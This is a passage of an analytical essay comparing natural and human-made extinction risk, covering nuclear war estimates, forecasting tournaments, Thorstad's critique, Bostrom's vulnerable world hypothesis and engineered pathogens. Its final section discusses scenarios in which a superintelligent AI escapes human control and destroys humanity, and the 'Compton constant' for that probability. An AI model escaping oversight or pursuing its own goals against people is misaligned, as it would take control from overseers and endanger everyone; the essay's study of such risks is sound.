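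That would not make nature the greater danger, because the bounds are only upper limits. There is also reason to expect that if one risk is lower, the other is too, because anyone who thinks people in Tasmania or Patagonia would survive a nuclear winter should think they would survive most supereruptions as well.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues made a similar calculation for 1962 and got a much higher result. They used the low end of Kennedy's estimate of the odds of war during the Cuban missile crisis, 1 in 3, and assumed that 0.1% of nuclear wars lead to extinction through nuclear winter. This gives an extinction risk of about 1 in 3,000 for that year, which is more than four times their most cautious bound on natural risk (1 in 14,000) and more than 250 times their tightest bound.

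Both inputs are doubtful. The 0.1% is an assumption, and it is ten times Oman's highest estimate. With McGeorge Bundy's odds of 1 in 100 instead of Kennedy's, the risk for 1962 drops to 1 in 100,000, which is below the bound of 1 in 87,000. Also, 1962 was probably the most dangerous year of the nuclear age, while the natural bounds are averages over a very long time. If 1962 had been the only dangerous year since 1949, a risk of 1 in 3,000 would average out at 1 in 231,000 a year. That is still almost four times the tightest natural bound, but it depends on both Kennedy's odds and the assumed 0.1%.

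### Ord's estimates and the forecasting tournament

In *The Precipice*, Ord gave his best guess of the chance that each hazard will cause an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. Two years later, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 89 superforecasters and 80 experts estimated the chance of extinction by 2100. The institute counted a fall in the world population below 5,000 as extinction.

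The table compares Ord's figures with the tournament's medians. The superforecasters' medians come from Rose Hadshar's summary of the AI forecasts, written with the Forecasting Research Institute. The experts' nuclear figure comes from the institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk*, and their total comes from *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*.

| Cause | Ord, existential catastrophe | Superforecasters, extinction | Experts, extinction |
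|---|---|---|---|
| Natural causes other than disease | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 23,000 | – |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 56,000 | – |
| Nuclear weapons | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,400 | 1 in 180 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | – | – |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | – | – |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 1 in 10,000 | – |
| AI | 1 in 10 | 1 in 260 | 1 in 33 |
| Other human-made risks | 1 in 50 | – | – |
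| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 | – | – |
| Total | 1 in 6 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 17 |

Nuclear weapons contribute very little to the gap between Ord's estimates of natural and human-made risk. He puts the risk from nuclear war at ten times the total natural risk, and adding climate change and other environmental damage raises the ratio to thirty. The rest of the 1,700-fold gap comes from newer or future technologies. AI and engineered disease make up about 70% of the human-made risk he lists, and nuclear war about 0.5%. Someone who accepts his nuclear estimate but thinks the fears about AI and engineered disease are mistaken should therefore expect a much smaller gap.

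In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk given in February 2024, four years after the book came out, Ord explained why he had not rated nuclear war higher. He said there is no known scientific pathway from a war with current arsenals to extinction, and no solid account of how such a war could end civilisation for good. His 1 in 1,000 estimate is largely an allowance for what researchers may have missed. If the chance of nuclear war is 1% a year, a war this century is 63% likely, and his estimate implies that about 1 in 630 such wars would be an existential catastrophe. At 0.25% a year, it implies about 1 in 220.

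In the same talk, Ord described how the risks had changed but gave no new numbers, because his figures were heavily rounded and none had moved far. He thought nuclear risk had risen because Russia had invaded Ukraine, arsenals seemed likely to grow, and the MacArthur Foundation, which had supplied about 45% of the money for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction, had stopped funding the field. On pandemics and AI, he saw large changes but no clear direction.

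He thought climate risk had fallen, partly because countries were on course to emit much less than in the worst scenarios. Climate scientists had also become more confident that extreme warming was unlikely. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change now considers it 95% likely that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the Earth by less than 5 °C. This weakens another reason Snyder-Beattie and colleagues gave for ranking human-made risk above natural risk, which was a rough 2009 estimate of a 1% chance of 20 °C of warming.

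The superforecasters put total extinction risk far below Ord's figure, although his figure also includes catastrophes that leave survivors and covers about twenty more years. But their ratio of nuclear to natural risk is close to his. They thought nuclear weapons were about 17 times as likely to cause extinction as natural causes other than disease. According to *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, the tournament's question on non-anthropogenic causes left out natural pathogens, as Ord's natural total does. The institute asked about pathogens in a separate survey afterwards because its funders worried about spreading dangerous information. Including natural pandemics lowers the ratio to about 12.

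Ord and the superforecasters roughly agree about nuclear and natural risk but not about AI, contrary to Hadshar's claim that they agree on the ratios between all three. Ord thinks AI is 100 times as dangerous as nuclear war, while the superforecasters' median estimates imply that it is about five times as dangerous. They differ even more on engineered pandemics. Ord's estimate of the chance that these destroy humanity's future is more than 300 times the superforecasters' estimate of the chance that they cause extinction.

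The superforecasters' median estimates for individual causes add up to about 0.5%, half of their 1% median for the total. They estimated the total separately, and some may have included causes that nobody asked about. Medians of separate questions also need not add up, even if every forecaster is consistent, because the median forecaster may be a different person for each question.

### Catastrophes that people survive

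The tournament's superforecasters also estimated the chance, by 2100, of a disaster that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. They put it at 4% for nuclear weapons, 2.1% for AI and 0.05% for natural causes other than disease. By their estimate, nuclear weapons are 80 times as likely as asteroids, volcanoes and other non-biological natural hazards to cause such a disaster.

The superforecasters thought a natural pandemic had a 1% chance of killing that many people, slightly higher than the 0.8% they gave an engineered one. If we include natural pandemics among natural risks, nuclear weapons are only about four times as likely as nature to cause a global catastrophe. Whether the human-made risk of catastrophe is overwhelmingly greater therefore depends on how we classify pandemics. The classification makes little difference for extinction, because the superforecasters thought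 a natural pandemic was very unlikely to kill nearly everyone.

The 13 nuclear specialists put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe at twice the superforecasters' estimate, and the chance of nuclear extinction at 0.55%, more than seven times the superforecasters' estimate. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that the two groups may disagree more about nuclear winter than about the chance of war. Some participants thought that even a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic winter, while others doubted that a global war would. Sceptics also said that many nuclear winter researchers had campaigned for arms control.

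Participants also disagreed about how to use the nuclear record. Most thought the base rate of a nuclear catastrophe was zero, since the bombs dropped on Japan killed far fewer than 10% of humanity. Others started from one or two hostile uses of nuclear weapons in 77 years. Some used the "rule of three", which divides 3 by the number of years without an event and gives about 3.9% a year for 77 years. This is the survival formula with a stricter cut-off. It gives an upper bound, so treating it as a best estimate would greatly exaggerate the risk.

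### Are the numbers only guesses?

ÓhÉigeartaigh writes that extinction risk is hard to estimate because some of the events are extremely rare, others have never happened, and several disasters may interact in ways too complicated to calculate. S. J. Beard, Thomas Rowe and James Fox reviewed the methods for estimating such risks in 2020. They found no single best method and criticised researchers for often repeating figures that came from applying existing methods poorly.

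Ord asked readers not to treat his numbers as completely objective or precise. A rough number is still useful because it lets others see exactly where they disagree. A reader who is told only that nuclear war poses a "serious" risk cannot tell whether the writer means 1 in 10 or 1 in 10,000. But people may remember the number and forget the warning. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* points out that readers might anchor on his figures and keep their own estimates too close to his. If they do, later estimates that resemble his are only weak evidence that he was right.

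For the same reason, we should not give much weight to the agreement between Ord's 1 in 6 and the 19% risk of extinction by 2100 in a 2008 survey that ÓhÉigeartaigh cites. Bostrom wrote the survey with one co-author, and he and Ord worked at the same institute in Oxford.

Other writers who have studied these risks reach very different numbers. The philosopher David Thorstad thinks Ord's estimates for climate change and engineered pandemics are too high. *Critical review of 'The Precipice'* (Fodor, 2020) challenges Ord's estimates for AI and pandemics. Hadshar's list of earlier forecasts gives Fodor's own estimate for AI as 0.0005% by 2120, or 1 in 200,000, which is 20,000 times lower than Ord's and below Ord's estimate for natural causes. The gap reflects different beliefs about whether anyone will build an AI system powerful enough to threaten humanity and whether people could control it.

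### How errors multiply

Many of these estimates are products of several uncertain numbers, so the errors can multiply. Published figures for the yearly chance of nuclear war run from about 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 50. Figures for the chance that such a war causes extinction run from Oman's 1 in 100,000 to the 1 in 1,000 that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues assumed. Multiplying the two low figures gives a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 500 million, and multiplying the two high ones gives 1 in 50,000, which is 10,000 times greater. The tightest bound on natural risk, 1 in 870,000, lies between these results.

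This exaggerates the problem slightly, because the two numbers are unlikely to both be at the same extreme. If each is typically wrong by a factor of ten and the errors are independent, their product is typically wrong by a factor of about 26 rather than 100. An error that large is still enough to reverse the comparison between nuclear and natural extinction risk.

However, uncertainty raises the average estimate of human-made risk more than that of natural risk. Suppose someone thinks it equally plausible that 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000 nuclear wars would end in extinction. The average is about 1 in 2,000, much closer to the higher figure. With a 1% yearly chance of war, this gives an extinction risk of 1 in 200,000 a year, above the tightest natural bound. Uncertainty about natural risk cannot raise its average nearly as much, because our survival for 200,000 years makes high rates so implausible.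 This is the best argument for ranking human-made risk higher, and it doesn't require a precise estimate.

The argument that even a small chance of extreme danger amounts to a serious risk can be misused. Someone could call smartphones a serious extinction risk just by assuming a small chance that they are extremely dangerous. The argument is only as good as the case for taking the higher estimate seriously, and that case has to describe how the disaster could happen. For nuclear war, researchers can describe the cooling and the famine in detail, but not how the last survivors would die.

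### Who makes the estimates?

People who think extinction is a real danger are more likely to study it, so a survey of specialists tends to produce high estimates. Many of the tournament's experts also came from the effective altruism movement, which has promoted and funded much of the work on existential risk. About 42% of the experts had attended one of the movement's meetings, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

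The superforecasters provide a partial check, since they earned their title by predicting more ordinary events. They gave much lower figures than the experts but still put human-made extinction risk far above natural risk. A survey of 478 college graduates produced higher figures than either group, with a median of 2% for nuclear extinction by 2100, so people who chose to study extinction are not the only ones concerned about it. But the graduates' answers are weak evidence about the size of the risk, because their median was 1% for both 2030 and 2050, which suggests that many of them used 1% to mean "very unlikely".

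Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of argument, neither the specialists nor the superforecasters had changed the other side's views much, even though the tournament rewarded persuasive arguments.

The organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward accurate forecasts, so they scored participants on how well they predicted the forecasts of others. The best scorers tended to give lower risks. Among the top fifth of superforecasters, the median for extinction from AI was 0.088%, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. The same pattern held among the experts, but the top fifth included only five AI specialists. We do not know whether this skill carries over to predicting events. The superforecasters were also a fairly small group who had often discussed forecasts with one another, which gave them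 an advantage in guessing each other's views.

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's shorter-term questions had been resolved, allowing the first real test of accuracy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both were much more accurate than the public. The similar accuracy of superforecasters and experts removes one reason to prefer the superforecasters' lower figures.

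Both groups had underestimated progress in AI, and the superforecasters were further off. On MATH, a test of mathematical problem-solving, the experts had given AI a 21.4% chance of reaching the level it did and the superforecasters had given it 9.3%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. This matters for the comparison with natural risk because the superforecasters' estimates depended on how soon advanced AI would arrive. Those who answered a follow-up survey had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at about 0.2% during the tournament. In the survey, they put it at 1%, assuming that by 2070 AI could cheaply replace human labour or change the world as deeply. Faster progress should therefore have raised their estimates, unless they also became more confident that people could control the technology.

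### What survives a tenfold error

If every estimate of human-made risk were ten times too high, Ord's total would fall to about 1 in 60 a century, still some 80 times his combined figure for natural causes and natural pandemics. The superforecasters' total would fall to 1 in 1,000, about 16 times their equivalent figure. If both sets of natural estimates were also ten times too low, human-made risk would still be greater in each case, but the superforecasters' ratio would shrink to less than two.

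The claim that nuclear weapons alone pose a greater extinction risk than nature is much less secure. If Ord's nuclear estimate were ten times lower, it would be 1 in 10,000, equal to his estimate for natural causes even without pandemics. With the same reduction, the superforecasters' nuclear estimate would be only slightly higher than their natural one. The nuclear specialists' estimate would still be about nine times the superforecasters' natural estimate, but it comes from 13 people.

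Superforecasters put the chance of nuclear weapons killing a tenth of humanity at 4%. Even if we cut that to 0.4%, it is still eight times their estimate for natural causes other than disease. But it would be lower than their 1% for natural pandemics, so nuclear weapons would then be the greater danger only if we exclude those pandemics from natural risk.

The case that human-made extinction risk is far greater than natural risk therefore rests mainly on AI and engineered disease. The tightest upper bound on natural extinction risk is about 1 in 8,700 per century. The superforecasters' estimate of the combined risk from AI and engineered disease is about 34 times that bound, and Ord's is more than 1,000 times it. These estimates could be too high by that much, since Fodor's and Ord's estimates for AI alone differ by a factor of 20,000.

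## Will the danger that began with nuclear weapons last?

Even a risk that looks tolerable for one century can accumulate until humanity is unlikely to survive it. Humanity's chance of lasting ten centuries would be (5/6)^10, or about 16%, at Ord's estimate of 1 in 6 a century. It would be 99.9% at 1 in 10,000, his estimate for natural causes other than disease. The table also includes the superforecasters' total of about 1 in 100 and Ord's nuclear estimate of 1 in 1,000, with each risk held constant from century to century.

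| Risk per century | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | 10,000 years | 1 million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 6 | 16% | 1 in 83 million | practically zero |
| 1 in 100 | 90% | 37% | practically zero |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99% | 90% | 1 in 22,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.9% | 99% | 37% |

For humans to have a fair chance of surviving a million years, the lifespan of a typical mammal species, total existential risk would have to fall close to its natural level and stay there.

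### State risks and transition risks

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) defines a state risk as one that builds up with the time spent in some condition. Living with nuclear arsenals is a clear example. If the chance of a nuclear war is 1% a year, the chance of avoiding one for 1,000 years is about 1 in 23,000. At 0.05% a year, it is 61%. Bertrand Russell had already argued in a 1945 speech, quoted in EA Forum's *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, that it was not enough to make war rare, and that "great and serious war has got to be abolished".

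A transition risk comes from passing through a change, and it ends when the change is complete. Bostrom compares it to crossing a minefield, where running twice as fast does not halve the danger. The fear that the first atomic test would ignite the air concerned a transition risk. If air could burn that way, the test would have been just as deadly after thirty years of work as after three, unless the extra time had revealed the danger. Bostrom also treats the arrival of superintelligence, AI that exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task, as mainly a transition risk.

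The distinction affects how fast we should want technology to advance. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that faster progress can lower the total risk because humanity spends less time at each dangerous level of technology. In the 2025 version, they add that standing still is not safe once a risky technology exists. This is true of nuclear weapons, since the arsenals would remain even if all research stopped. But new inventions do not make old ones disappear, so progress shortens the nuclear danger only if it brings better defences or makes governments more willing to disarm.

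Disarmament would also carry a transition risk. A dozen hidden warheads matter little when each side has thousands, but they could decide a war if everyone else had none.

### The case that the danger is temporary

Carl Sagan called the present the "time of perils". In *Pale Blue Dot* (1994) he imagined that many civilisations discover science, gain the power to destroy themselves, and then either learn to limit it or perish. Parfit wrote in *On What Matters* (2011) that humanity would survive its most dangerous period if it acted wisely over the next few centuries. Ord calls this period the Precipice and expects it to last a few centuries at most.

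Their view has three premises. The first is that power has grown faster than the wisdom to use it. Nobody can measure wisdom, but the nuclear record fits the claim. The United States and the Soviet Union had enough weapons to threaten human survival by about 1960, but they did not sign a treaty limiting their long-range missiles until 1972.

The second premise is that people can reduce the risk. Humans cause most of it, so they can stop causing it. They have already dismantled most of the nuclear warheads that existed in the 1980s, though the danger may not have fallen as much as the number of warheads.

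The third premise, that the reduction can be permanent, is much harder to defend. New START lasted only 15 years. Permanent safety would have to survive thousands of changes of government, while people still knew how to build a bomb.

Ord also argues that a risk as high as 1 in 6 cannot last long, because humanity will either reduce it or succumb to it. This is true, but we can't infer from it which will happen.

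### Thorstad's objection

David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* (2023) that a high existential risk makes it less valuable to protect humanity this century, unless the risk will soon fall sharply. Many people, by contrast, read Ord's estimates as a reason to put existential risk ahead of almost everything else.

He starts from a simple model that Ord had used. Every century of human life has the same value, *v*, and the same risk, *r*, and every catastrophe means extinction. The expected value of the future is then

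*v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

At a risk of 20% a century, the future is worth only four centuries like ours. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

If the risk is the same every century, halving it for this century alone adds half a century to humanity's expected survival, whatever the level of risk. At 20%, halving the risk raises the chance of surviving this century by ten percentage points, and survivors can expect five centuries on average, counting this one. The gain is 0.1 × 5, or half a century. At 2%, the chance rises by only one point, but survivors can expect 50 centuries, so the gain is the same. If we instead remove one percentage point of risk, the gain is ten times greater at 2% than at 20%.

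The answer changes if the danger is temporary. Suppose the risk stays at *r* for *N* centuries and then drops for good. Reducing this century's risk by a fraction *f* now adds

*fv*[1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*] + *fr*(1 − *r*)^(*N* − 1) × *V*

where *V* is the value of the safe future. The first part is always less than one century. The second can be enormous, because *V* can be, but at a risk of 20% it shrinks by a fifth with every additional dangerous century. The table gives Thorstad's results for a 10% cut in a 20% risk, measured in centuries like ours.

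| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

The gain is very large only if the danger is short and the time after it is very safe. Thorstad compares a person who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend with one who faces the same chance every day for a year. The person facing a dangerous weekend should try hard to survive until Monday. The one facing a dangerous year might as well enjoy the time, because they will almost certainly die whatever they do.

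He then examines three reasons to expect such safety and finds them all weak. The first is that humanity will grow wiser. Thorstad replies that neither Sagan nor Ord explains how this would happen, or how it would make the risk hundreds of times smaller. He estimates that uniting the largest countries would give their leaders at most twenty times as much reason to prevent extinction, since they would care about everyone rather than just their own citizens. This estimate omits the main benefit of unity, that countries under a common government would have far less reason to point nuclear weapons at each other.

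The second reason is wealth. In a 2020 paper, Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that richer societies gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose, so they should spend more on safety until the risk falls towards zero. Thorstad objects that Aschenbrenner's model ties risk to consumption, whereas the greatest dangers come from new technology. The model also assumes that societies spend the right amount on safety. In practice, each country would rather let others pay, because the benefits go to the whole world.

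The third is that people will settle other planets. This would help humanity survive an asteroid strike, since asteroids are very unlikely to hit two planets in quick succession, but natural hazards make up a tiny part of Ord's total risk estimate. People who could kill everyone on Earth with a disease could probably also get it to Mars.

### How strong are the replies?

Carl Shulman, the researcher who interviewed Oman about nuclear winter, gave the most direct reply in a 2022 comment, which EA Forum's *Time of perils* reproduces. He thinks existential risk will probably approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives. Cheap sensors, barriers and sterilisation would stop dangerous germs. Neutral countries would be rich enough to live through a nuclear winter, and local production would let industry regrow after a disruption. Space settlements would add protection. AI that serves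 human purposes could block hostile AI and enforce a ban on weapons of mass destruction for billions of years.

Thorstad's paper deliberately leaves out the argument that AI could end the dangerous period, so it does not answer an important part of this case. Some of the predictions on Shulman's list are also much easier to believe than others. A rich country could use known methods to store food or grow it without sunlight. But a ban that holds for billions of years has no precedent, and the system needed to enforce it might itself be dangerous. *Charting the precipice*, by Rethink Priorities, describes futures in which even well-behaved AI does not bring safety, for example because it speeds up other dangerous technologies.

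A stronger reply is that the danger only needs a reasonable chance of being temporary. If there is a 10% chance that it lasts two centuries and then falls to 0.01% a century, Thorstad's formula still makes a 10% cut in this century's risk worth about 16 centuries on average. If the later risk fell to one in a million a century instead, even a 1% chance of that future would make the cut worth about 160 centuries. Thorstad shows that high present risk is not enough to justify such values, but only very strong doubts about the three reasons would eliminate them. Someone who refuses to let minute probabilities of huge benefits decide everything can still accept this argument, because 1% and 10% are not minute.

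Economists disagree about whether danger encourages safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner now treat technology as the source of the risk, which meets part of Thorstad's objection to the earlier model, and they argue that growth can also speed up the invention of safeguards. In the model of *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), a higher extinction risk makes people care less about the future, because they may have none, and so weakens their incentive to prevent extinction. High risk might therefore perpetuate itself. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's hopeful result depends on good policy, and the poor record of nuclear disarmament is a reason to doubt that governments will adopt it.

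The debate remains unsettled. Thorstad (2024) argues in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that common calculations greatly overstate the value of reducing the risk. In May 2025, Mathers asked in *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms* whether any leading supporter of work to reduce existential risk had replied at length. Readers pointed him to a comment by Shulman. Trammell said earlier writers had already refuted Thorstad, but Trammell's own detailed argument concerned a different paper.

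Much of the case for preventing a nuclear war does not depend on this dispute. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a war kills all 8 billion people alive, reducing that chance by a tenth saves 800,000 lives on average, not counting anyone born later. Thorstad accepts that benefits to people alive today could justify some efforts.

### What if nuclear weapons had been easy to make?

People who hope the danger is temporary assume that humanity can learn to control each new technology before being destroyed by it. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom considers whether some technology might be impossible to control in a world like ours. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and people could not uninvent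 it.

In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction while out for a walk. A bomb based on it needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. In his main example, Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass had been enough.

Szilard would have tried to keep the idea secret, but he could not have persuaded other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why. If he had convinced the American government to ban nuclear physics, dismissed researchers would have wondered what was so dangerous, and some would have worked it out. Spies would have passed on the secret, or scientists abroad would have discovered it themselves.

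After the first few cities burned, governments might have confiscated glass and batteries. People would still have hidden some, and a few would have used them for extortion, for revenge or out of curiosity. In Bostrom's optimistic version, people abandon the cities and live without electricity, under constant surveillance, and the authorities execute anyone they catch with forbidden materials. In the pessimistic version, society collapses into nuclear civil wars. Survivors who rebuilt would face the same danger as soon as they relearned how to make glass and generate electricity.

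Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make devastation extremely likely, unless the world becomes much better at controlling what people and states do. He defines devastation as a disaster at least as bad as the death of 15% of humanity, or a halving of the world economy for more than a decade. Humanity could recover from many such disasters, so a vulnerable world does not necessarily face extinction. Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

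The danger in the example comes from the number of people who would have the weapon. If one person in a million would destroy a city given the chance, there are 8,000 such people in the world, and the threat of punishment would not stop them all. Nine governments have real nuclear weapons, and deterrence has at least some effect on them because each has a country to lose.

Governments could still be the problem if the technology rewarded them for attacking first. Bostrom imagines a world in which submarines were easy to track and missile launches were hard to detect. Neither superpower could have counted on being able to retaliate, so in a crisis each would have had a strong reason to strike first.

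### Would surveillance and world government help?

Bostrom sees little hope in stopping technology altogether, which he thinks would be nearly impossible and also disastrous. He also doubts that changing what people want would help much. Halving the number of people who want mass destruction might cut the risk from a weapon that is easy to make by only 5% to 10%, because nobody knows beforehand how few attackers it would take to cause a catastrophe. That leaves policing good enough to stop almost anyone who prepares an attack, and global governance strong enough to make every country take part.

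To show what such policing might involve, he describes a system in which everyone wears a collar with cameras and microphones. Software analyzes the recordings and alerts officers to anything suspicious. He calculates that the system would cost 140 dollars per person per year, less than 1% of the world's output. Countries might need to build it in advance, since that takes years and a dangerous recipe could spread within hours.

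Bostrom does not recommend the system, and he admits serious drawbacks. A despot could use it to crush all opposition, and an intolerant majority could use it to enforce conformity. If a harmful ideology captured a world government, no rival country would be left to show that life could be better.

This objection is more serious than he acknowledges, because a permanent world tyranny would itself be an existential catastrophe, while many of the disasters the system is meant to prevent would not be. Suppose the system removed a 10% chance of devastation, and one in twenty such disasters would be permanent. It would reduce existential risk by 0.5 percentage points. If it created more than a 0.5% chance of permanent tyranny, total existential risk would rise, although the system might still save many lives.

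The surveillance system might also fail at its main task. Software that wrongly flagged one person in 100,000 worldwide each day would send officers after 80,000 innocent people. Governments would run the system, and they have built far deadlier weapons than any private group. Bostrom concedes that tighter control within countries could worsen conflict between them.

In a blog post also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson objects that extreme and unlikely cases are a poor basis for policy. He also says he has never seen a data series showing that small groups are becoming able to do more harm with guns, bombs, germs or computers. The second objection is a fair challenge, and biology is the best field in which to test it.

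### Are engineered pathogens becoming easier to make?

An engineered pathogen is a germ that someone has deliberately altered or built. Unlike a bomb, it can reproduce, so a small release could in principle reach the whole world. The equipment for working with it is also useful in medicine and ordinary research, whereas enriching uranium takes a large plant that other countries may detect. Bostrom argues that if a team of five people with modest skills needed a year to make a crude atomic bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could make a disease that killed billions, one success anywhere would be enough to cause a global catastrophe.

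Some of the necessary steps have become easier. In 2002 American scientists announced they had built poliovirus from its published genetic sequence. In 2017 a Canadian team announced it had rebuilt horsepox, a much larger virus related to smallpox, from DNA ordered by mail, at a cost of about $100,000. But these were expert teams, and copying a known virus is much easier than designing a worse one.

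Actual attacks give less support to the idea that destruction is easy. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but its attempts to spread disease in the early 1990s are not known to have killed anyone. It then turned to nerve gas and killed 13 people on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States, and the FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at an army laboratory. No one has yet caused a pandemic with an engineered weapon. These cases are old, however, so we can infer little from them about what a similar group could do with today's tools.

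Hanson is therefore right that past harm shows no rising trend, but such a trend would be a poor warning of a danger that could arrive in a single event. The number of people able to carry out an attack is a better measure. Suppose, for illustration, that each capable person has a one-in-a-million chance of trying in any year, and that one attempt in 100 succeeds. The annual risk is then 1 in 100,000 with 1,000 capable people and about 1% with a million. No one has reliably counted how many people could do it today.

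The forecasting tournament suggests that the world is not yet close to Bostrom's black ball. Superforecasters gave a 0.8% chance of an engineered pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity, which is far from "extremely likely". Even Ord's much higher estimate for engineered disease would leave a 97% chance of getting through the century.

Matt Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, used the tournament's forecasts to examine whether such dangers outweigh the benefits of science. In his model, a time of perils begins when many people become able to engineer biological weapons. At the rate of harm the experts' forecasts imply, the return on science is only about 5% lower if the danger starts next year rather than in 15 years. The starting date therefore has little effect on whether science as a whole is worthwhile, but it could matter a great deal for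 particular lines of research. Bostrom recommends slowing the most dangerous ones while speeding up protective technologies such as better outbreak monitoring.

Some measures could also make an attack harder without watching everyone. Bostrom suggests background checks for staff in some laboratories, and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order so that individuals do not need their own machines. These measures resemble the control of enriched uranium because they guard the few places that a dangerous project has to rely on. They will work as long as such places exist, but they would do little to stop a government that wanted the weapon.

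## How is the nuclear case used to argue about the danger of AI?

Many AI researchers expect advanced AI to be the next technology that could threaten the whole species, and they often argue this by comparing it with the atomic bomb. Advanced AI means the most capable systems in use today and the stronger ones companies are trying to build. Many current systems can work as agents, running programs, using websites and carrying out long tasks without a person approving each step. As far as anyone knows, superintelligence does not exist yet, but several companies are openly trying to build it.

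The main fear is that people would lose control of such a system. In *Which Future?* (2026), the physicist Michael Nielsen describes this scenario, in which a superintelligent system pursues its own goal, becomes extremely powerful and destroys humanity because that is convenient, much as humans have wiped out many species without hating them. Nielsen himself worries most that superintelligence would discover cheap and simple ways to cause mass destruction.

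### How the comparison entered public debate

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence warning, the *Statement on AI Risk*. It called for treating extinction from AI as "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". According to the announcement *Statement on AI Extinction*, the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Meta's executives did not sign.

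The sentence gives no probability or explanation of how AI would kill anyone, so people with very different views could sign it. It ranks AI with nuclear war as a priority, which is a weaker claim than saying the two are equally dangerous. The Los Angeles Times (2023) asked whether the warning was a marketing ploy. A company that calls its product dangerous is also advertising the product's power, but that motive cannot explain why university scientists signed too.

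Elon Musk has claimed that AI poses a "significantly higher risk" than nuclear weapons (quoted in Klyman and Piliero, *AI and the A-bomb*, 2024).

By the autumn of 2026, politicians and company heads were arguing about whether to slow AI development. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, urged companies to "pace the frontier" together. President Trump saw no reason to. Kluth's *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors* quotes Trump's view that "whoever wins AI wins". Then Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, warned that people could lose control of a superintelligence, as Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports. Another Common Dreams article, *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines*, likens AI leaders to Herman Kahn, the strategist who in 1960 assured Americans that most survivors of a nuclear war could lead normal, happy lives.

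### A danger with no track record

Humanity's long survival before nuclear weapons provided no information about the risk they would pose, and the same is true of superintelligence. The survival formula sets no upper limit on the risk from a technology that does not yet exist.

The case for worrying about AI has to rest on what the technology could do. Its lack of a track record is not evidence of danger, just as it isn't for smartphones.

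Nielsen argues that AI is dangerous because it could speed up research. Human research has already produced nuclear weapons and the means to alter viruses, and superintelligence might find new dangers ten or a hundred times faster. Suppose human researchers have a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of finding something that ends civilisation. If AI did a century of research every year, the chance would rise to about 1% a year, or 63% over a century, unless defences improved as quickly. Nielsen doubts they would, because new defences often depend on laws and institutions that change slowly.

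The 1 in 10,000 figure is invented, though. Much research also has to wait for experiments that more thinking can't speed up. Nielsen calls his graphs of the danger heuristic rather than rigorous, and says people's intuitions about the danger vary with their professional background.

Nuclear history supports both sides of the argument about AI. Aston's fear that a nuclear reaction could spread through the Earth's hydrogen was groundless. Nuclear winter was a more serious danger, but nobody calculated it until more than twenty years after the superpowers had built enough weapons to cause one.

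### The Compton constant

Before the Trinity test, physicists calculated whether the bomb could ignite the atmosphere. The MIT physicist Max Tegmark wants AI companies to make a similar check. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025), which he co-wrote, defines the "Compton constant" as the probability that powerful AI will escape human control. It is named after Arthur Compton, who supposedly approved the test because the odds of disaster were low enough.

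Engels and colleagues call that story apocryphal. They give Compton's figure as less than 3 in 100,000, but The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) gives it as 1 in 3 million, which is 90 times lower.

Tegmark told The Guardian that companies "have to calculate the percentage", not just say they feel good about their systems. He hopes that a figure agreed by several companies would create the political will for international safety rules. He calculated a 90% probability that highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat.

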